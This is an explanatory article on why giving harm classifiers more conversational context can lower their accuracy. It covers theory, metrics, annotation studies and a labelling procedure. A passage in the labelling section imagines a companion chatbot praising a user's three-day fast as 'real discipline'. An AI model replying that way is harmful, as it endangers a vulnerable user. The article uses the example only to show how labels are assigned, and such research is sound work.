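# Why more conversational context can make harm classifiers less accurate

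## What a harm classifier reads and how its errors are counted

A harm classifier is a program that labels text as harmful or harmless. Websites run them on user comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' requests and the model's answers. The target is the message, reply or action the classifier is judging. The context is everything else the classifier receives, such as earlier turns, retrieved documents or the output of software tools.

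Earlier messages can change what a target means. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a comment that reads "Keep the hell out". A moderator who sees only those words will probably call them toxic, but the comment answers a question about the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Context can also make a harmless-looking comment seem toxic. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Nope, I don't think so" as a reply to "might it be that I am sincere?".

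Several studies have found that classifiers do no better when they receive the conversation along with the target, and in some of these studies they missed more harm than they did without it. This is surprising because extra information provably cannot make the best possible classifier worse.

### Why an ideal classifier cannot lose and a trained one can

The best possible classifier, known as the Bayes classifier, works from the true probability of each label for every possible input and always picks the likelier label. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2012), in *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features*, write out the proof for two classes and independent yes/no features. Take one fixed input. Let *a* be the probability that it occurs and is harmful, and *b* the probability that it occurs and is harmless. The classifier picks the larger, so its error on this input is min(*a*, *b*).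 Now add one yes/no fact about the context, which holds for a share *c* of the harmful cases and a share *d* of the harmless ones. The error becomes

min(*ac*, *bd*) + min(*a*(1 − *c*), *b*(1 − *d*)).

This sum cannot exceed min(*a*, *b*). A classifier that kept its old answer whether or not the fact held would have the same error as before, and choosing the better answer in each case cannot increase that error.

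The paper is about diagnosing disease in sheep, but its numerical example also applies to harm classifiers. Suppose 30 percent of messages are harmful. With no other information, calling everything harmless gives an error of 0.30. Now suppose the classifier also learns whether a certain fact holds, which it does for 15 percent of harmful messages and 75 percent of harmless ones. When the fact holds, "harmless" is still the better answer, and the missed harmful messages add 0.045 to the error. When it doesn't, "harmful" is the better answer, and the wrongly flagged harmless messages add 0.175, for a total error of 0.22. If the fact were equally common in both groups, the error would stay at 0.30, so useless context does not make the ideal classifier less accurate.

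*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument from ideal predictors to computationally limited ones, such as real classifiers. It requires "optional ignorance", which means that the family of available models must include ones that ignore the extra input. Many machine-learning models meet this condition, since setting some weights to zero makes them ignore an input. When the condition holds, the best model in the family predicts at least as well with the extra input as without it.

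The guarantee covers the best model in the family, but training has to find that model from a finite sample. Kuncheva and colleagues describe the "peaking phenomenon", in which a trained classifier's error falls as features are added and then rises again, because finite data give only imperfect estimates of the probabilities. Consistent with this, the error bound that Xu and colleagues derive grows with the richness of the model family. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. A conversation adds many features at once, and posts whose label depends on context are rare in the usual datasets, so a classifier has little to learn from.

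A classifier's capacity also affects how well it can use context. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but is useless to a reader without the computing power to break the code. In a much milder case of the same problem, a small model may fail to connect a hint ten turns back with the target, even though the hint is in the input.

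Attention is the third limit. Most current harm classifiers are transformers, networks in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions through weights that sum to one. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that these weights must spread out as the input grows. If the raw scores behind the weights differ by at most δ, then at the standard setting no single token (a word or piece of a word) out of *n* can receive more than *e*^δ/*n* of the attention. The paper reports an average δ of about 5.7 in Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on a text of some 4,000 tokens. An attention unit with that δ can give one token at most about 7 percent of its weight at 4,000 tokens, and under 1 percent at 32,000. But the sharpest units had a δ near 15, for which the bound is above 100 percent at both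 lengths and so sets no limit. The theorem shows that attention eventually spreads out, but not that it has already done so in a given classifier.

The possible gain from context is also limited. As *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* explains, a new predictor can remove at most the error that earlier ones left, minus whatever error is unavoidable. If a classifier errs on 5 percent of targets read alone, adding the conversation can lower its error rate by at most five percentage points, but it can raise the rate by more than that.

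### Four kinds of classifier and what each receives

"Adding context" means something different for each type of system.

An encoder model turns the whole text into numbers in one pass, with every position able to draw on every other, and a small final layer converts the result into scores. GLiGuard, which Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, built with 0.3 billion parameters, is a current example. Its input is a single sequence: the names of the tasks and labels, a separator, then the text to judge. The simplest way to add context is to join it to the target. Xenos and colleagues did this with Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, by attaching the previous post to the one under judgement. The drawback is that joined text need not show where the target begins. An insult in the earlier post becomes part of the input even when the reply is polite. (Perspective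 was for years what Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day, after which nobody can rerun the older experiments on it.)

An encoder can also process turns without first joining them. The system in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) encodes each turn separately, condenses it into one vector, and only then lets the turns influence one another. Pooling means condensing many pieces into one, most simply by taking their mean or maximum.

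A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. One example is Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026, *Shieldstral*) trained a general model with 3 billion parameters on about 54 million examples, all recast as yes/no questions. Each input has an instruction that sets the strictness, a question such as whether the content promotes violence, and a document, which can be a prompt, a response, or both. In one training example, the document contains a request for instructions to make a weapon at home, followed by the assistant's refusal, and the correct answer is "no".

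Shieldstral writes no explanation. The software reads the model's raw scores for the two words "yes" and "no" and computes

*s* = *e*^*z*(yes) / (*e*^*z*(yes) + *e*^*z*(no)),

which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. When the gap is zero, *s* is 0.5.

A guard model receives context through a template that marks who said what. Shieldstral's developers varied these markings across seven families of formats so that the model would not depend on any one of them. Meta's Llama Guard series has a fixed template. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) shows that this template lists the forbidden categories, presents the conversation, and then asks for a verdict on either the user or the assistant. For longer dialogues, *TRACE* (2026) adapts the Llama Guard 3 prompt to hold the entire conversation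 and ask about the last message only. The wording of that request, which is easy to overlook, determines what the model classifies.

A prompted language model is a general model given written instructions to act as a judge. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) used GPT-4o-mini this way in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, giving it full transcripts as one of the baselines for their own detector. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between this type and a guard model, because OpenAI trained it to reason from whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it where harms are new or labelled examples are few. It is slower, though, and a dedicated classifier with tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

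A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors, which are the numbers the model computes at each token, rather than the text itself. Adding context gives the probe more activations to read, and the later ones already reflect the earlier text because the monitored model has processed it. An engineer who wants to remove the influence of the earlier text entirely must therefore run the model again without it. Pooling, the step that combines information across tokens, determines how much each token counts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) singles out the move from short to long inputs as a difficulty for existing probe designs.

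All four kinds have a limit on input length, and software often truncates longer text and scores the rest. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) lists a limit of 32,000 tokens, while a translation step in one of the comparison systems in *CourtGuard* (2026) accepted only 512, less than a page of English, and passed on at most 256. The policy text and template also count toward the limit. If the software cuts the beginning, the classifier loses early context. When the history is long, cutting the end can remove the target, and the classifier still returns a score. Truncation is easy to detect by counting tokens before and after.

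### From scores to errors

Take 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and suppose a classifier produces these (invented) counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 20 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5 percent. Some papers instead report "safe recall", which is 100 percent minus the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 125, or 64 percent.

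F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, which gives 0.71 here. It doesn't include the 855 harmless messages that the classifier correctly let through. Zaratiana and colleagues report a macro-averaged F1, which usually means the average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for harmless ones. That average would be 0.84 on these counts, so two papers can report quite different figures for the same performance.

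All of these numbers depend on a decision threshold, the score above which an item counts as flagged. For Shieldstral it is 0.5. If the operator of the invented classifier lowers the threshold so that it flags 90 of the harmful messages and 120 of the harmless ones, recall rises to 90 percent, but the false positive rate rises to 13 percent and precision drops to 43 percent. Neither setting is inherently right. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a pair of guard models called Aegis-Guard, with a Defensive version that treats borderline content as unsafe and a Permissive version that treats it as safe. In practice, results may change less gradually with the threshold than this example suggests. Liu and colleagues found that several guard models give most of their verdicts with over 90 percent confidence, so moving the threshold through the middle of the range changes few of them.

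ROC AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Both AUC and recall at a fixed threshold are useful for measuring the effect of context. If added context lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and AUC don't change, but recall at 0.5 falls, and a lower threshold restores it. But if context worsens the ranking, no threshold can restore the earlier performance. This happened in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), where a detector's AUC fell as its input grew from one turn to seven.

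Accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, is the most familiar measure and the least useful here. The classifier in the table scores 93.5 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues had annotators read 10,000 Wikipedia comments together with the preceding comment, only 151 were labelled toxic, so a program that flags nothing would be 98.5 percent accurate on that set. Before any safety training, Calvi and colleagues' base model also never flagged a violation, but its accuracy on their validation set was 37.8 percent because most items there were violations. In both cases, accuracy is just the share of harmless items in the test. Precision also changes with that share, even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same, so recall and the false positive rate are safer to compare across datasets.

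### Five possible causes of a drop

When recall falls or false positives rise after someone adds context, there are five main possible causes. The labels may have changed, because annotators who read the conversation judge some targets differently from annotators who did not. Dilution may have reduced detection by making the harmful text a smaller share of the input. Truncation may have removed the harmful passage, or the earlier turn that explained it. There may be a training mismatch, meaning that the inputs in use differ from those the classifier was trained on. This is a plausible cause for guard models, since *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports that they are trained and tested almost entirely on short text. Finally, the classifier may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes text harmful. One example is the number of turns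 in CoSafe, a set of conversations in which, as Mishra and colleagues point out, every harmful example has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn.

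## Decide what is being judged and label it in context

Changing the labels can lower a classifier's score even if the classifier works as well as before, so it makes sense to check the labels before looking for faults in the model. The right labels depend on whether the operator wants to know if a message is harmful on its own, harmful at the point where it appears in the conversation, or part of a conversation that is harmful as a whole.

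Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that they have eaten nothing for three days, and the chatbot answers, "That takes real discipline." The answer would be harmless on its own, but it is harmful as a reply to that user. A few turns later, the chatbot ends the conversation with "Sleep well!" That message is harmless even in context, although the conversation as a whole is harmful. If a classifier given the whole conversation flags "Sleep well!" because of the earlier exchange, it is correct when the labels describe conversations, but an evaluation that uses message labels will count a false positive.

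### Three questions and their labels

In most older datasets, annotators judged each message alone. Raters for Civil Comments, a large archive of comments from news sites, saw replies without the comments they answered. But annotators who see no context may still imagine some. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a tweet dataset whose guidelines told annotators to think about the context in which a tweet might appear, and warns that such instructions risk making the labels more subjective.

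Labelling a target as harmful in context requires a rule for what to compare it with. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) judged each chatbot reply relative to the user message before it, because the same kind of reply can support someone with a minor worry and endanger someone in a crisis. Labelling also requires a rule for where the harm comes from. The annotators for *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) labelled single turns of companion-chatbot transcripts while reading the surrounding dialogue. They did not count trouble that began offline as harm from the relationship with the AI if the user merely told the chatbot about it. Without that rule, a classifier trained on the labels could learn to flag people for describing their problems.

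When annotators label whole conversations, their instructions must keep them from judging only the end. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of spoken dialogues, told raters that they "must consider all turns (not only the last turn)". *AICompanionBench* (2026) gives each of its 2,123 companion-chatbot conversations a single category. Developers can't use such a label to identify the harmful turn or to check whether a classifier flagged it.

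*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) recommends starting any annotation project by asking how people will use the resulting system. A website that deletes individual comments needs labels for whether each comment is harmful in its thread. A company deciding whether to offer a user help, or to review an account, may need a judgement on the whole conversation. Labelling messages in isolation suits a system that will only receive them that way.

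For some kinds of harm, labelling in context makes little difference. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes CASE-Bench, a set of 450 chatbot requests in 45 categories, each paired with one safe and one unsafe context. Each pairing received 21 human judgements. The researchers left out four categories when they reused the set. Annotators had called every request about child-related crimes unsafe in both contexts, and their judgements had not shifted significantly for evading law enforcement, non-sexual explicit content or social stereotypes. This is weak evidence that context never matters in those categories, because each has only about ten requests. But an operator could run a small trial of the same kind to find out which parts of a policy need the more expensive in-context labels.

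### Eight thousand tweets labelled twice

*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) describes the experiment that researchers most often cite as evidence that context makes classifiers less accurate. It is also the clearest demonstration of how much labels can change. The team started with a widely used dataset of about 100,000 tweets and tried to recover the messages that came before each one. This left 8,018 tweets with at least one earlier message. The team could retrieve 38 percent of the abusive tweets and 55 percent of the rest, because more of the abusive ones had disappeared from Twitter. The surviving sample is therefore probably milder than the original.

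Crowd workers first labelled every tweet as abusive or not after reading the preceding messages. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the same tweets without context. Each tweet got three judgements per round, and the majority determined its label. Workers labelled 800 tweets (10 percent) as abusive with context and 1,472 (18 percent) without it.

| Earlier tweets available | Number of tweets | Abusive, read alone | Abusive, read in context |
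|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,493 | 20% | 12% |
| 2–5 | 3,355 | 18% | 10% |
| 6 or more | 1,170 | 14% | 6% |
| All | 8,018 | 18% | 10% |

Menini and colleagues found that annotators saw less abuse the longer the context was. Reading the context doesn't explain all of that trend, since people who saw the tweets alone also found less abuse in those from longer threads. But the effect of context does seem to grow with length. Seeing the context reduced the number of abusive labels by 42 percent for tweets with one preceding tweet and by 56 percent for those with six or more.

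Swearing explains much of the change. In one of the paper's examples, a user jokes about the rude phone call they are about to make, and another user replies as the person on the other end, swearing and hanging up. Read alone, the reply looks like an attack. The team checked each tweet against a list of profanities and computed the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes/no variables, for whether a tweet contained a listed word and whether annotators called it abusive. Phi was 0.77 when annotators saw the tweets alone and 0.39 when they saw them in context.

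The team then trained three types of classifier on each version of the data. The best was BERT, an encoder model. On the isolated version, its input was only the tweet, and it reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.893. On the context version, its input was the earlier messages as one segment and the tweet as another, and its F1 was between 0.756 and 0.766, depending on the number of earlier messages. Nearly all of the loss was in the abusive class, where recall fell from 87 percent to about 52 percent with one earlier tweet. The false positive rate fell from 4.8 to 3.0 percent. F1 dropped even more for the other two classifiers.

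To test whether the context version had too few abusive examples to learn from, the team cut both versions down to the same size, with 800 abusive tweets in each. BERT then scored 0.903 on isolated tweets and between 0.766 and 0.783 with context, so class sizes do not explain the gap.

### Two changes at once

BERT's two scores differ in the labels as well as in the input, so the added context may not explain the gap between them. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) attributes the gap to that context, citing it as a demonstration that adding large amounts of context naively "can do more harm than good".

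| BERT's F1 | Labels from tweets read alone | Labels from tweets read in context |
|---|---|---|
| BERT reads the tweet only | 0.893 | not run |
| BERT reads the tweet and its context | not run | 0.756–0.766 |

The missing control is the upper right cell, where BERT would read only the tweet and be tested on the in-context labels. A score of 0.70 there would mean that context helped by about six points, while 0.80 would mean that it lowered the score somewhat. The published figures are compatible with either result. They show that in-context labels are harder to predict, which is close to what Menini and colleagues conclude when they call context-aware classification the more challenging task.

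The labels probably account for much of the drop. The phi coefficient, also called the Matthews correlation coefficient, is a standard score for yes/no classifiers. The two phi values are therefore the scores of a crude classifier that flags exactly the tweets that contain a listed profanity. Its input was the same in both rounds, but its score fell by half. BERT could use the same words to predict labels that came from isolated tweets, but those words were a much poorer guide to the labels once annotators had seen the conversation.

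The amount of context also made little difference. Going from one earlier tweet to all of them lowered BERT's F1 by 0.010, less than the spread between repeated runs, and context length had no statistically significant effect for any classifier. If earlier messages had seriously reduced accuracy, adding more of them should probably have reduced it further. This is weaker evidence than the missing control would be, partly because BERT's input was limited to 256 tokens and the longest threads may not have fitted. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) later tested a target-only model on a corrected version of the in-context labels, and it also did poorly.

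### Whether the new labels are better

A label that changes after people read the whole thread is not necessarily more accurate, because a long thread may tire them or its tone may influence them. Anuchitanukul and colleagues therefore reviewed the 1,070 tweets, about one in eight, whose label differed between the two rounds. The label had changed from abusive to harmless in 81 percent of them and from harmless to abusive in 19 percent. One of the three researchers read them all and sorted them by the likely reason for the change.

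| Reason for the change | Share of changed labels |
|---|---|
| The context was needed to judge the tweet | 55% |
| The isolated label was a mistake, whatever the context | 21% |
| The in-context label was a mistake, perhaps because the context misled annotators | 10% |
| The tweet was unclear either way, so the choice was arbitrary | 14% |

One tweet in the "misled" group called the US president a "disgusting excuse for a human". Annotators considered it abusive when they saw it alone, but not after reading a thread about sexual assault allegations against him. The researcher thought it was abusive with or without the thread. Other readers might disagree, and since only one person sorted the tweets, nobody knows how often a second judge would have chosen the same categories.

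If the percentages are right, context made a real difference to about 590 tweets, or 7 percent of the collection, which is well below the raw count of changes. Some of the other changes might have appeared if the same workers had labelled the tweets twice without context, but Menini and colleagues did not test this. Random inconsistency cannot explain the whole shift, however, because it would produce about as many changes in each direction. The fall in abuse also remained after Anuchitanukul and colleagues removed the arbitrary cases and reversed the labels they thought mistaken, with 10.4 percent of the remaining tweets labelled abusive.

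They also used 250 of the tweets to examine what kind of context accompanied each label change. When a label changed from abusive to harmless, the context was usually neutral (69 percent of cases), and the tweet often used swear words only for emphasis. One such tweet cursed snakes in reply to news of a man found inside a python. When a label changed from harmless to abusive, the context was most often negative (42 percent of cases), and political arguments were a typical setting.

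This suggests that the direction of the shift depends on the kind of conversation, and other datasets support this. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context*, ran the most carefully controlled comparison. Ten trained annotators labelled 10,759 YouTube comments on videos about COVID-19, first in their threads and two weeks later in random order without context. Two people judged each comment in each round, and nobody saw the same comment twice. Here context increased the harm that annotators found. The share of comments they labelled acceptable was 2.5 percentage points higher when they read the comments alone. One comment suggested disinfecting a room with a bomb. Both annotators who read it alone accepted it, but the two who knew that the video showed the US president meeting members of Congress called it violent. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had also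 found that context moved labels mostly toward toxic, though in a sample of only 250 comments.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) showed annotators posts about eight social groups, first alone and then inside short conversations written by a language model. Adding context tended to change labels from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, Black people and women, and from toxic to harmless for the other five groups. The invented conversations may not resemble real ones, so the exact pattern might not hold on real platforms. Still, a team cannot assume that the shift on its own platform will match one measured elsewhere.

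Ljubešić and colleagues also provide the best evidence that labels improve with context. They measured agreement between annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. It was 3.5 points higher in context on average, and higher for eight of the ten annotators. The gain was larger for replies than for top-level comments, as one would expect if replies depend more on what came before. Agreement is only a partial measure of quality, as the researchers acknowledge, because people can agree on a wrong answer. But the result suggests that in-context labels can be harder for a classifier to predict without being noisier.

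### Finding the posts that need context

Labelling in context costs more when annotators have to read more, and for most posts it changes nothing. Xenos and colleagues measured how often it matters. They took 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, which already had labels from raters who had seen only the post, and had five new raters judge each one with the preceding post in view. For each post they computed

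δ = (share of isolated raters who found it toxic) − (share of in-context raters who found it toxic).

A positive δ means that context made the post look less toxic. It was zero for 66.1 percent of posts, positive for 24.3 percent and negative for 9.6 percent. When the researchers reduced the scores to toxic or non-toxic, 94.7 percent of posts kept the same label.

The finding that a third of posts changed score overstates the role of context. The researchers say the original project used ten raters per post, so one vote gave a score of 10 percent, which five raters cannot produce. As Ljubešić and colleagues point out, the raters were also different people, probably recruited through another platform, so some of the difference may come from who was judging. The same caution applies to the large gap that Yue and Vance (2026) report in *"You" Is Not Toxic*. The original raters judged 7.2 percent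 of nearly the same posts toxic, while those who saw the parent post judged 1.2 percent toxic.

At the rate Xenos and colleagues found, a random sample of 1,000 posts would contain only about 53 whose yes/no label changes with context. They therefore proposed a separate prediction task, in which a model estimates δ to find the posts whose context is worth reading. Their best model, based on BERT, used only the target post and identified context-sensitive posts with a ROC AUC of 0.80. Adding the parent post did not improve performance in preliminary tests. The researchers suspect that a reply such as "NO!!" is enough on its own to show that its meaning depends on context.

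To test the model, the researchers used it to select the 250 posts most likely to be context-sensitive from a pool of two million, and compared these with 250 random posts. New raters judged both sets in context, and 99 of the selected posts were context-sensitive, against 43 of the random ones. The random figure is as high as 17 percent because the test for context sensitivity was more lenient than requiring a changed yes/no label. Using the model therefore produced more than twice as many useful examples for the same amount of labelling. It could also be used to alert human moderators when to open the thread. It would be a poor filter where missing a case has serious consequences, since 151 of its 250 top choices did not need the context and it presumably missed many posts that did.

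### A labelling procedure

These studies suggest the following steps for a team that is building a test set or training data.

1. Write down the decision that the classifier will support, and derive the question from it. State whether the label belongs to a message or a conversation. Add rules for difficult cases, such as quoted abuse and harm that a user only describes.

2. Fix how much context annotators see, and try other amounts on a small sample. For *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), the researchers used a language model to relabel a fifth of their dialogues with windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns. Switching to a different labelling model changed three to five times as many labels as quadrupling the window did. In a case like that, a longer window is a lower priority than better annotators.

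3. Draw a random sample for testing, and add a second sample that is rich in context-sensitive posts. Keep them apart. Recall and false positive rates from the enriched sample do not describe ordinary traffic, but the random sample may contain too few context-dependent cases to show whether the classifier handles them.

4. Collect labels both with and without context, using the same pool of annotators and the same instructions. Follow Ljubešić and colleagues in never giving one person the same item twice. Have a few hundred items labelled a second time *without* changing the condition, to learn how many labels change by chance.

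5. Make sure that annotators read the context. The annotation screen in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) showed the parent comment first and revealed the target only after a short delay and a click. The tool behind *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) logged whether annotators had consulted the context. Xenos and colleagues asked raters of their later samples whether the parent post had helped.

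6. Store every individual vote and not just the majority, along with relevant facts about the annotators. Suvarna and colleagues found that people who belonged to the group a post was about disagreed with outsiders on 27.5 percent of posts. Disagreement on that scale could pass for an effect of context if the two rounds had a different mix of annotators.

7. Have at least two people review the items whose label changed, using categories like those of Anuchitanukul and colleagues. Correct the clear mistakes, and remove the arbitrary cases or mark them as uncertain.

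8. If a language model does any of the labelling, compare it with humans who saw the same context. Yue and Vance found that such models mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12 percent of non-toxic comments that did not contain the word or its variants, and 51 percent of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread address people more often, so Haiku wrongly reported that toxicity rises with depth, and showing it the parent comment made the error larger. A classifier trained on labels like these would learn the same shortcut, and a test set labelled by the same model would not reveal it.

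## Compare the classifier with and without context on the same labels

A team with in-context labels can run the control missing from the Twitter experiment by Menini and colleagues. The team runs the classifier on the same targets with and without the context, and scores both runs against those labels. If nothing else differs, any change in the score comes from the context.

### What to hold fixed and what to report

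Both versions should start from the same base model and get the same labelled examples, amount of training and tuning effort. Both should learn from labels assigned with the context visible, because a target-only version trained on labels assigned without it would be at a disadvantage unrelated to its input. The team should set each version's decision threshold on separate validation data so that both have the same false positive rate there. Otherwise, a uniform drop in scores could look like worse detection.

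Some classifiers, such as commercial services, cannot be retrained. A team can still run one with and without the conversation to decide whether to include it. The result won't show whether a classifier trained with context would benefit from it.

A single overall score can hide the effect of context, since most labels don't depend on it. Suppose context changes the label of 50 out of 1,000 targets, and the classifier with and without context labels these (invented) numbers of targets correctly.

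| | Target only | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Label is the same with or without context (950) | 912 | 893 |
| Label changes with context (50) | 10 | 29 |
| All (1,000) | 922 | 922 |

The classifier is 92.2 percent accurate with or without context, but with context it correctly classifies 19 more context-dependent targets and 19 fewer ordinary ones. A report should therefore give recall and the false positive rate separately for each group.

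Testing only on the examples whose labels changed is not enough. A target-only classifier that agreed perfectly with annotators who saw no context would get all 50 wrong by definition, so almost any change to its answers would look like an improvement.

Xenos and colleagues tested Perspective on their 10,000 news-site comments with and without the parent comment (the one that the target replies to). Joining the parent to the target made no visible difference to the average error over all the comments, but it clearly reduced the error among comments whose share of toxic votes moved by at least 20 percentage points when raters saw the parent. The researchers take this as a benefit of context, but joining a harmless parent may merely have lowered Perspective's scores. That would also reduce the error, because raters who saw the parent usually found the comment less toxic. Reporting the error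 separately for comments whose share of toxic votes rose and those whose share fell would help to tell these explanations apart.

Since both versions judge the same targets, a statistical test can ignore the targets that both get right or both get wrong. McNemar's test uses the number *b* that only the target-only version gets right and the number *c* that only the version with context gets right. If the two are equally accurate, the quantity

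(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. Suppose a test set has 30 harmful targets, and context lets the classifier catch six that it used to miss but makes it miss two that it used to catch. Recall rises by 13 percentage points, yet the statistic is only 2.0, so the gain could easily be chance.

### A fair test with about 30 toxic comments

Pavlopoulos and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison in 2020, using comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. They first gave 250 comments to two groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the parent comment and the title of the discussion. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2 percent). Nine of these were labeled toxic only by the group that saw the context, and four only by the group that didn't.

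The researchers collected two separate sets of 10,000 comments each. Workers found 59 toxic comments in the set labelled without context and 151 in the set labelled with it. The researchers trained classifiers on each set but always tested them on held-out comments from the in-context set. The classifiers included BERT and a BiLSTM, a small network that reads text in both directions. To add the parent comment, the researchers either encoded it with a separate BiLSTM or joined it to the target comment with a separator between them. They also tested Perspective and a version of BERT trained on 100,000 comments from Civil Comments. Both had been trained on target comments alone, so the researchers joined the parent comment to the target only at test time.

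The table shows ROC AUC in percent, with the standard error over five random splits of the data. The first two classifiers learned from in-context labels.

| Classifier | Target only | Parent encoded separately | Parent joined to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 56.38 ± 1.51 | 58.00 ± 2.70 | – |
| BERT | 73.49 ± 1.49 | 74.46 ± 1.84 | 73.54 ± 3.36 |
| BERT trained on Civil Comments | 78.08 ± 1.50 | – | 81.69 ± 2.22 |
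| Perspective | 79.27 ± 2.87 | – | 81.89 ± 2.79 |

None of the designs improved scores consistently. When BERT was trained instead on labels from annotators who saw only the comment itself, it scored 75.94 without the parent comment and 74.60 or 73.29 with it, depending on the design. Perspective's gain of 2.62 points was not statistically significant.

The paper concludes that there is no evidence that context improves toxicity classifiers. That describes the results fairly, but the experiment had little chance of finding such evidence. Each test split contained 2,000 comments, of which about 30 were toxic, and the matching training split had about 90 toxic comments. Perspective's score had a standard error of 2.87 over five splits, so it typically varied by about six points between splits. The difference between its two versions probably varied less, since both scored the same comments,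 but the researchers also used a strict significance threshold of 0.01. The two classifiers with the most training data each improved by about three points with context, so the results are as compatible with a modest benefit as with none.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues think context made little difference because so few comments depend on it. Such comments were rare in the set of 250 but common among the toxic ones. Of the 16 comments that were toxic in context, nine were toxic *only* in context. Toxic comments were also rare in the two larger sets, at 0.6 percent and 1.5 percent. The counts in the set of 250 are small, and some labels would have changed by chance. But if nine in 16 is even roughly the right proportion, a target-only classifier has little evidence for identifying about half of toxic comments.

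### Losses when the context and target are one text

Anuchitanukul and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that context can make a classifier less accurate. They trained BERT classifiers on six conversation datasets, using the same labels for every version of the classifier and changing only how it received the context.

The simplest version with context joined the target and the earlier messages into one text. Another used BERT's built-in segment markers to separate the context from the target. A third encoded each message separately with BERT, used a small recurrent network to summarise the earlier ones in order, and passed this summary and the encoded target to the final layer. The scores are F1 for the toxic class.

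| Dataset | Average words (context + target) | Target only | Joined | Two segments | Encoded separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, hate speech | 141 + 48 | 0.803 | 0.669 | 0.799 | 0.809 |
| Gab, hate speech | 63 + 28 | 0.906 | 0.842 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Adversarial dialogue | 32 + 10 | 0.661 | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.649 |
| Reddit, abuse | 50 + 31 | 0.511 | 0.478 | 0.509 | 0.525 |
| Twitter, abuse | 50 + 20 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.390 | 0.400 |
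| Dialogue with chatbots | 96 + 15 | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.763 |

(Gab is a far-right social network. For the adversarial dialogues, crowd workers continued existing conversations with offensive messages designed to fool a classifier.)

Joining the context to the target text lowered F1 on all six datasets. Encoding the context separately removed most of the loss, scoring slightly above the target-only version on four datasets and slightly below it on two. The researchers also tried two other ways of encoding context separately and highlight the best result for each dataset, which slightly overstates the benefit of context. The last column of the table shows the same design for every dataset.

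F1 doesn't show whether a classifier missed more harm or raised more false alarms. For the Reddit abuse data, the paper also gives false positive rates of 18 percent for the target alone and 14 percent for the joined text. Together with the F1 scores and the number of toxic comments, these rates imply that adding context lowered recall from about 62 to about 51 percent, so the classifier missed more harm. Part of that fall may come from a shift in scores that a lower threshold would correct. On the Twitter data, by the same calculation, recall hardly changed, while the false positive rate rose from 31 to 36 percent.

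The researchers attribute the losses to truncation because the joined texts were often too long for the model. They did not test this separately, and it is unlikely to explain most of the losses. BERT accepts 512 tokens, and the adversarial dialogues averaged about 42 words with their context. The classifier lost less on the chatbot dialogues, which were more than twice as long. The researchers also arranged the joined text so that truncation would remove the oldest messages first, which could deprive the classifier of useful context but should not make it worse than a classifier that receives none.

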